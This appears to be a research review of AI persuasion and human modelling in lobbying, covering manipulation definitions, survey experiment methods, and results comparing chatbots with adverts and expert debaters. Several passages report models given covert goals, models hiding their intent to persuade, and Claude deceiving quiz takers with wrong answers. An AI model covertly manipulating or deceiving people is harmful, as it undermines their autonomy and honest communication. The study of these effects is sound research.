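# AI persuasion and human modelling in lobbying and public opinion: what the evidence shows

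## What do persuasion and human modelling by AI mean, and how are they measured?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Human modelling is the use of AI to predict people's opinions, choices or reactions. Both interest companies, unions, charities, governments and anyone else who wants to influence a public decision. Researchers have mostly studied AI persuasion through typed conversations between a chatbot and members of the public who have agreed to take part in a survey. They know much less about how it affects lawmakers, officials, or people in everyday life.

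Organisations can try to influence a public decision by persuading different groups of people. In direct lobbying, an organisation or its hired representative makes a case to the lawmaker or official who will decide. In a mobilisation campaign, or grassroots lobbying, the organisation asks citizens to contact that official. In advertising, it addresses the same citizens without such a specific request, hoping that opinion will shift and that politicians will notice. A water company fighting a new pollution rule might brief the environment minister, send its customers a letter to sign, and buy advertisements about household bills. An experiment on the opinions of ordinary people bears most directly on the advertisements, because the letter works only if people act, and the minister has advisers, prior knowledge and meetings with rival lobbyists.

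Astroturfing imitates mobilisation by making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, cite reports that the Chinese government enlists people to post in its favour, and argue that automation could supply many impersonators much more cheaply. Astroturfing can work without persuading any citizen on the issue, as long as someone mistakes the posts or letters for public opinion.

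### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers use "persuasion" in a wide and a narrow sense. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it to cover rational argument, manipulation and mixtures of the two, while other writers reserve it for rational argument. The wide sense has become common in AI research because, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) explains, a person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both rational argument and manipulation in the same conversation. In this wide sense, manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect.

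That definition is usable, but philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) finds counterexamples to each of the main proposals. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, subliminal advertising would count, if it worked, but nagging and peer pressure would not, because the target notices them and thinks about them. If it includes any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview would also count. Defining it as trickery includes Iago's treatment of Othello but again leaves out nagging, while defining it as pressure includes nagging but leaves out misdirection. Defining it as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds a similar difficulty with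 chatbots. A model prompted to guilt-trip someone into a donation fits the "bypassing" definition well, but charm does not seem to.

In lobbying, it is harder to say whether selecting accurate facts counts as manipulation. A chatbot might give a voter twenty accurate facts about a tax, all favouring the same side. The voter could check each one, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about nudges, purely informational influence might still manipulate through the choice of what to include. Human advocates also choose their facts, and few people call a barrister manipulative for doing so. The answer seems to depend largely on whether the voter knows that the chatbot is an advocate. This fits an influential account of manipulation as hidden influence, though nagging, which is done openly, is a problem for that account too.

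Persuasion is also hard to define because the word ordinarily implies intent, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend anything. Burtell and Woodside therefore leave intent out of their definition. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had not designed it to convince anyone of that.

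What researchers measure also depends on how they define harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates harm in the process (an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning) from harm in the outcome (a belief or choice that is bad for that person). It measures the first by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and uses changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for the second. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. Harmful outcomes can also occur without manipulation, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that rational persuasion may cause harm while fully respecting a person's autonomy. Researchers therefore have to read the conversations to tell whether argument or trickery produced a shift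 in opinion.

### Language models and models of people

The persuader in nearly all of this research is a language model, an AI system that has learned from text how to write and hold conversations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers build one. In pre-training, the developer feeds an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable connections, and an algorithm changes the strength of those connections when the model makes mistakes. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves by training it on examples of the desired behaviour, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the others.

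A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator of a chatbot gives the model and that users normally do not see. It involves no training. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give their model a covert goal. In one condition they also instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques; in another they instructed it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A campaign can write a system prompt in a few minutes, while post-training takes data, computing power and the right kind of access to the model.

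Human modelling can use the same technology to simulate people's answers or behaviour. A digital twin is an AI model built from one person's data to answer or act as that person would. Researchers judge it by comparing its answers with the person's own. Synthetic respondents are AI-generated stand-ins for members of a population. An organisation might question them instead of a survey panel or focus group.

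A campaigner could use such a model to predict how a given person or group would react to each of several draft messages, then send the one with the best prediction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, automated this process inside a conversation. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier persuasive conversations to predict from a dialogue how far the other person's belief would change. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. An older example is Meta's program Cicero, which played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private. Cicero predicted what the other players intended to do and fitted its messages to those predictions. It came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only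 afterwards that they had played against a machine.

Unlike public opinion, the game Diplomacy has fixed rules and a score. Predicting what people think is also different from predicting what would change their minds. A model might accurately predict that a farmer opposes a pesticide ban and still be useless for choosing an argument that would persuade that farmer. Evidence that AI can predict opinions is therefore weaker evidence that it can help change them than it first appears.

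### The standard experiment

Most of the numbers in this field come from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, assign them at random to messages or conversations, and question them afterwards. The design of Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, with British adults from the recruitment site Prolific, is typical:

1. Participants rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 and explain their view in writing.
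2. A computer assigns them at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group has a text conversation with a model that has instructions to argue for the position. These conversations ran for 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rates the same position again, and the researchers debrief them.
5. The researchers compare the average final ratings of the two groups.

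With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in politics, age, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference in the final ratings must come from the conversation or from chance. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic, so that merely chatting to a machine could not explain a difference between the groups.

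The choice of control group changes what a result means. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side. Their figures therefore measure how much a chatbot adds to one-sided reading, and are not comparable with figures from a study whose control group talked about something unrelated.

Suppose that after the conversations the control group's average rating is 50 and the treatment group's is 58. The effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 8 points, or one person in five by 40 points and the rest not at all, so the effect does not mean that 8% of people changed sides.

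Whether 8 points is a lot depends partly on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation measures that spread; suppose it is 25. Dividing the effect by it gives

8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations,

a figure that one can compare with results from a study that used a five-point or seven-point scale. The unit has a trap in it, because the same 8 points would be 0.8 standard deviations on a question where people mostly agree and the spread is only 10.

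Chance also produces differences between groups, and a confidence interval shows how large a part it could have played. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval in the example is

8 ± 1.96 × √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000) ≈ 8 ± 2.2,

or roughly 5.8 to 10.2. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group the interval would run from about 1 to 15, and the study could hardly tell a trivial effect from a very large one. When an interval excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant. In practice they can narrow the interval by taking account of each person's first rating, which explains much of the spread in the second.

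Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Researchers file their hypotheses and method of analysis before they see the results, so they cannot try twenty comparisons and report only the one that came out well. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 comparisons of people who had and had not seen a campaign advertisement, and nearly all the effects were close to zero. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on how people rated a candidate, readers would have seen one large success and three backfires.

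Some ways to study AI influence are cheaper and quicker. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists several in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, including tests of whether a model refuses to manipulate and conversations between a model and a simulated user. However, they show only what the model writes. A simulated user is also a model of a human, so the test is only as good as the simulation.

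### What a survey result leaves open

Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to give a chatbot their attention, whereas a field experiment randomises messages under conditions close to ordinary life, where people can ignore them. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online political advertisements, which appeared more than 1.1 million times in total, and found a very small effect on the Democratic share of the actual vote, measured by precinct. Field experiments with chatbots are rarer, though researchers have run one on covert persuasion, in which a chatbot does not tell its users that it is trying to change their minds.

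Rating scales also don't measure what people do, so some studies add a choice involving real money. Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, so an effect of one percentage point means one extra penny donated per person. They note earlier work in which an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A mobilisation campaign that changes people's attitudes therefore may not get them to act, for example by making a phone call.

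The measured effect also depends on when participants give their second rating. Most studies collect it within minutes of the conversation. When the same team contacted participants in its attitude experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Both figures are valid measures of persuasiveness, but the later one matters more to a group trying to shift public opinion before next year's budget than to one trying to win a vote tomorrow.

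### Persuasion before AI

Political scientists spent years measuring the effects of ordinary campaigns before chatbots arrived, and their estimates are small. Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential race on 34,000 people, while a control group saw a car insurance advertisement. The political advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects were about equally small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

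Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, examined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing and advertising, including nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in a general election is zero. From the existing studies, they calculated that contact in the last two months persuades perhaps 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Contact many months earlier often appeared to work when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect decayed before election day. One canvassing organisation had some success by running experiments early in the campaign to identify persuadable voters, then concentrating on them. This is a kind of human modelling, but Kalla and Broockman stress that it takes a great deal of money and works only in some elections.

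Comparing a chatbot's 10 or 12 points with that zero is unfair in at least one respect. Kalla and Broockman explain their zero largely by party labels, because by the end of a general election voters know which side they are on and have heard the arguments. On ballot measures, where the ballot paper shows no party, campaign contact moved the vote by about 3 points. Lobbying campaigns usually concern a policy rather than a candidate, so the 3 points are the more relevant figure from the field. For a survey experiment, the fair benchmark is higher still. Bengio and colleagues list one with 25,982 participants in which short AI-written messages on policy issues moved opinion by 9 points, compared with 8 points for the human baseline.

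## How far can an AI system move a person's opinions and actions?

### Voters and candidates

Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact does little to change votes in a general election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot does more, in experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, and participants knew that the AI system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

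In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the version arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved people in all three countries studied towards the candidate they had liked less.

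A likely Trump voter can move 3.9 points on such a scale and still vote for Trump, so the shift alone is weak evidence of an effect on votes. It is still large for a message about a presidential candidate. Lin and colleagues say their effects were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements, and Coppock and colleagues' estimate of a little over 1 point for a presidential advertisement is consistent with this. Roughly a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found remained more than a month later. If that proportion holds for the Trump voters, they kept about 1.3 points, close to the effect of an advertisement just after people watch it.

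### Policies, and a direct comparison with advertisements

Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that those experiments used different people in different settings, so they tested chatbots and advertising in the same experiment. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific. One group considered whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Some watched a human advocate make the case in a 30-to-60-second video, others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots, and the rest watched a video unrelated to politics.

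The advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the least persuasive, xAI's Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

The advertisement moved opinion by 13.5 points, compared with about 1 point for presidential advertisements. The gap may be partly because people have probably thought less about tuition rules than about Donald Trump, and partly because the two studies measured opinion differently. The chatbot's effect was about 50% larger than the advertisement's, a smaller advantage than one would expect from comparing chatbot studies with the older advertising studies. The chatbots also had more room to make their case. In the median conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, perhaps four minutes of speech at a normal pace, and the participant wrote 68.

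The other group considered whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, with the chatbots arguing against. The comparison is weaker here because a technical fault made the advertisement appear as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from their own earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. They criticise other researchers for this sort of cross-study comparison, although their earlier study closely matched the new one in its setting.

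Shifts of 14 to 20 points look bigger than the 10 to 12 points common in studies that use a 0 to 100 scale. Much of this is a matter of counting. Chen and colleagues turned a five-point agreement scale into two categories, support and everything else, so a person who moves one step from neutral to mild agreement counts as a full convert. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report one conversation in both ways. As part of a longer field experiment with American registered voters, they had a chatbot argue openly against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Opinion moved by 0.49 on a five-point scale. Such a scale is four points long from end to end, so this equals

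0.49 ÷ 4 × 100 ≈ 12 points

on a scale of 0 to 100. When they treated one of the questions as a vote for or against $1,500 a month, the same conversation shifted 21% of the votes. A lobbyist quoting the second number and a sceptic quoting the first could both be reporting the experiment correctly.

### Which models move people most?

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 6,157 people and newer models. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot moved the share of people on its side, with the two issues pooled.

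| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 20.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 16.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

An earlier Claude model had also come first in August. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the overall figures have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could easily change places. The gap between the top and bottom models is more certain. On the minimum wage alone, Claude moved 16.7% of people and Grok 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points, a difference of 6 points, give or take about 4. Velez and colleagues found something similar in a separate survey experiment on Prolific. A newer Claude model shifted opinion on basic income by 0.82 standard deviations, and the Chinese model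 DeepSeek V3.2 shifted it by 0.56, although these estimates are also imprecise.

Chen and colleagues tested only two policies, and the chatbots might rank in a different order on another two. By comparison, the 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues. For a campaign, the choice of model probably matters less than whether people will talk to a chatbot at all. The developers' safeguards did not block either experiment. Every chatbot did as instructed in August, and in November Chen and colleagues noticed a single refusal, in which Claude set out both sides of the argument instead.

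### The pooled picture

In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a systematic review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. The review is "living", meaning that it is updated as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite one of its pooled results: across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

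That average is a useful yardstick, but a campaign couldn't use it to predict its own effect. Conspiracy theories are an unusual target because evidence can contradict them and the chatbot has the facts on its side. Whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month is partly a question of values, which might make opinions on it harder to move. The open conversation with registered voters about basic income did have a slightly smaller effect, of 0.36, but both Prolific results on the same policy were larger than 0.45, so the topic evidently isn't the only thing that matters.

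All of these experiments used typed conversations. The figures may not apply to phone calls or spoken assistants, which would change the pace, how many facts fit into a minute and how easy it is to end the conversation.

### From opinions to actions

A mobilisation campaign needs people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults for two experiments with real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Woodland Trust and Refugee Action. The researchers instructed the models to persuade each participant to sign without revealing that goal. A control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant then went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to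 receive emails from the organisation and clicked a button.

The conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment used several new strategies designed to prompt action, but they can't account for the whole increase, because giving facts about the issue, the only strategy used in both experiments, also had a larger effect the second time (about 16 points instead of 12). Some of the models and two of the petitions also changed between the experiments.

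The effects were smaller when the action required more money or effort. Participants in the first experiment had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of it, or about 8p each. They could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Writing to a member of parliament or attending a public meeting takes more effort than signing a petition, donating or clicking, so the petition figures probably overstate what a grassroots lobbying campaign could achieve.

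The effect on opinions was modest by comparison. In the second experiment support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, even though the share of people who signed it rose by nearly 20 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were also not the ones that collected most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

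These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, so they don't show that a person's opinions are unrelated to that person's actions. They also rest on very few data points. A standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so there could still be a fairly strong relationship. The results for particular strategies are better evidence. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to gain signatures. Having participants plan when, where and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments gained 20.6. A chatbot allowed to combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

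All eight strategies worked, though, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants were paid to have the conversation, suggest that getting people to have one may be a bigger obstacle than choosing the right technique.

### Who moves most?

The petition experiments partly explain the split between opinions and actions. The change in opinions came mainly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that this pattern was not explained by supporters having less room to move up the opinion scale. An animal welfare charity that wants 50,000 signatures for a pig farming reform would therefore do best to send its chatbot to people who already support the reform. A farmers' union trying to turn the public against the same reform has to reach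 people who disagree with it, and it can learn little about its chances from the signature figures.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, every model was also more persuasive when it argued for the minimum wage or in-state tuition, the more Democratic positions, than when it argued against them. The researchers suggest that the models may argue better for that side, that conservative participants may be easier to persuade, that Prolific may attract unusual conservatives, or that the result may be peculiar to these two policies. The basic income experiment gives some support to the last explanation. In its open conversations, supporters of the policy moved by 0.42 standard deviations when the model argued against it, while opponents moved by only 0.22 when the model argued for it. That result is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for left-wing arguments.

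People who trust AI seem to be more persuaded by it. *Just the Facts* (2026) combines a new experiment on conspiracy beliefs with two older ones, for a total of 2,594 participants, and reports a larger drop in belief among those who had agreed more strongly beforehand that they trust new AI technologies. Nobody assigned people to trust AI, so some other trait that goes with trust might be responsible. The evidence on people with strong opinions is thin. In the basic income experiment, participants further from the middle of the scale moved somewhat less in the open conversation, but this result depended on how Velez and colleagues analysed the data.

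The source of the participants may matter too. In Velez and colleagues' work, the open conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations, well below either result from Prolific participants on the same policy. The designs differed in other ways, and the voters had spent three months using an AI assistant. Still, it is possible that people who regularly take surveys for money are easier to persuade, or more inclined to go along with what they think the researchers want.

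### Are participants only saying what researchers want to hear?

After spending seven minutes with a chatbot that argues against the minimum wage, a participant can guess what the researchers hope to find and might report more agreement than they feel. Psychologists call this a demand effect. If it explained most of the results, the experiments would mainly be measuring participants' willingness to please the researchers rather than changes in their opinions.

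The petitions make it less plausible that participants were trying to please the researchers, because signing meant giving a campaign group their name and email address and agreeing to hear from it again. Still, signing takes little effort, and someone willing to tick a box to please a researcher may be willing to sign a petition for the same reason. Donating was a bigger sacrifice because the money came out of participants' own bonuses, but the donations were small.

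Differences between persuaders are harder to attribute to participants being polite to the researchers. The tuition advertisement and the chatbots pushed in the same direction in the same survey, and the chatbots did about 7 points better. People may feel more obliged to agree after a conversation than after a video, but Claude also did better than Grok, and participants had no obvious reason to be more polite after talking to one chatbot than the other.

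Warning people about AI persuasion provides another, less conclusive test of the demand explanation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before a conversation in which a model tried to change their attitudes or beliefs. Across two studies with about 3,200 people, the warning reduced the persuasive effect by roughly 46%. This could count against the demand explanation, since participants complied less when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But the result could also fit that explanation, because a warning suggests to participants that the researchers want them to resist.

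The most informative test comes from an early stage of Velez and colleagues' field experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with an AI assistant, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to weigh its benefits and harms. Both groups had the same task, so neither had much more reason than the other to think the researchers wanted a particular answer. The favourable version still shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and the difference was 0.10 three weeks later, which is hard to explain as politeness. The effect was less than half that of the open conversation about basic income, but the gap doesn't measure the share due to demand, because the topics differed and a balanced discussion is a stricter comparison than a chat about something unrelated.

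## Does AI persuade better than skilled people?

Until 2025, research suggested that language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. It found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, give or take about two.

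Results varied widely around that average. About three quarters of the variation is estimated to reflect real differences between the studies rather than chance, so AI probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and 5 of the 12 comparisons used older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In 7 of the 12, the model wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation.

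Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, treats the pooled result as an early point in an upward trend, with AI overtaking people once newer models hold live conversations. The meta-analysis only weakly supports this. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, topic and format together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But GPT-3 also did better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that twelve results are too few to separate the effects of that many factors.

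### Paid persuaders and a quiz

One of the seven studies paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade for doing well. The latest version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,242 people recruited through Prolific, most of whom took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

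Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 10.3 points for wrong answers but only 3.5 points for right ones, perhaps because human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, which left little room for improvement. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Deception by a human reduced that to 62.4%, and deception by Claude reduced it by about twice as much, to 55.1%.

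Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave it roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Confidently rejecting a human's false argument made no significant difference to how often they went along with that person afterwards. A campaign that uses a deceptive chatbot might therefore persuade people well in the first conversation but less well later.

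A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was less favourable to AI. DeepSeek did significantly better than people only at deception. Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, who had a motive to try hard but no particular skill. Those persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

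Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited persuaders with both motive and skill for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They released the study in June 2026 and revised it in November, renaming it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions. As each participant arrived, a website randomly matched them with a human persuader or an AI model for a text conversation, without telling them which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the same group's 2025 study.

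The researchers chose one group of human persuaders by tournament. Over three weeks, 1,154 ordinary Prolific users competed through four elimination rounds, and about the top tenth were invited to face the AI models. Another group were debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

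| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

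Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. In every row the two effects add up to nearly 13 points, which is how far the AI models moved opinion relative to the control group. The top four performers in each class won between £250 and £1,000, except among the random laypeople, where the best tenth got £10 each. Tournament winners and debaters also earned an average of about £8 per conversation, with the amount depending on how they did relative to the AI.

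Skill and preparation evidently helped, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the random laypeople. The canvassers' experience seems to have helped less, because they did no better than the tournament winners, who had no professional training. However, the differences among the skilled groups are small enough to be due to chance.

No individual clearly beat the AI models either. The highest estimate for any one person, a debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each person had only about 8 to 25 conversations, so luck had a large effect on their results. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a method that pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their class, which makes a very high estimate unlikely even for someone that persuasive. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were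 significantly above the AI's. If every human had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by luck alone.

The AI models led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Their lead was 8.7 points among participants who had disagreed with the position beforehand and 3.7 among those who had mostly agreed. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. Knowing more about the issue also reduced the lead modestly, from 7.0 points to 5.4, but a minister or a committee specialist knows far more about a policy than almost anyone in the sample.

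### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

The researchers then tried to close the gap from both sides. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations.

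After coaching, the debaters wrote messages 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. They became 1.0 point more persuasive, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect at all. The AI's lead over debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the AI models in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table pools all three experiments.)

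Slowing down the AI worked much better. Before coaching, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In a separate condition, the researchers delayed its replies by an average of 92 seconds and instructed it to keep them as short as the debaters' replies. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers set a new target each day using the formula

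target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the length they wanted on average, p is the share of the conversations already collected and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, for example, and the researchers wanted 51, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

The slower, terser AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models without the limits. Because participants were randomly assigned to the slow version, this is good evidence that the limits removed the AI's lead. The researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

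At best, champion debaters with eight hours of coaching tied with the AI, and only when it was limited to about a fifth of its usual words and had to wait a minute and a half before each reply. A campaign has no reason to impose either limit on its own chatbot.

### Do more claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the AI won because it gave people more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the slowed version about 12. The size of the gain from coaching implies that debaters went from about three claims to between four and five.

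They then compared 13 groups of conversations, called conditions, such as those with random laypeople or with a particular version of the AI. Conditions with more claims moved opinion further, and a line fitted to the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions (R² = 0.89). The number of claims is on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling goes with about the same extra persuasion, whether from 3 claims to 6 or from 18 to 36. The fit was about equally close among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone.

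The 89% figure compares groups, like the correlations in the petition experiments, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The conditions also differed in other ways. Debaters make more claims than random laypeople, but they have also had years of practice at choosing and ordering arguments. The unrestricted AI made more claims than the slowed one, but it also wrote more and replied faster. Anything that increased along with claims across conditions would show a similar relationship with persuasion.

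Some other evidence also supports the idea that the number of claims explains the difference between AI and human persuaders. When the researchers put words and claims into the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. After they adjusted for the number of claims, little difference between AI and human persuaders remained. Participants' ratings are consistent with this explanation too. People who talked to the slow version rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who talked to the ordinary AI. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were only 6 or 7 points lower.

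The coached debaters did as well as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so they must have had some other advantage, possibly better arguments or a better sense of what the other person cared about. Adjusting for the number of claims also can't replace randomly assigning people to hear more or fewer of them, because the adjustment may remove the effect of anything that tends to accompany claims.

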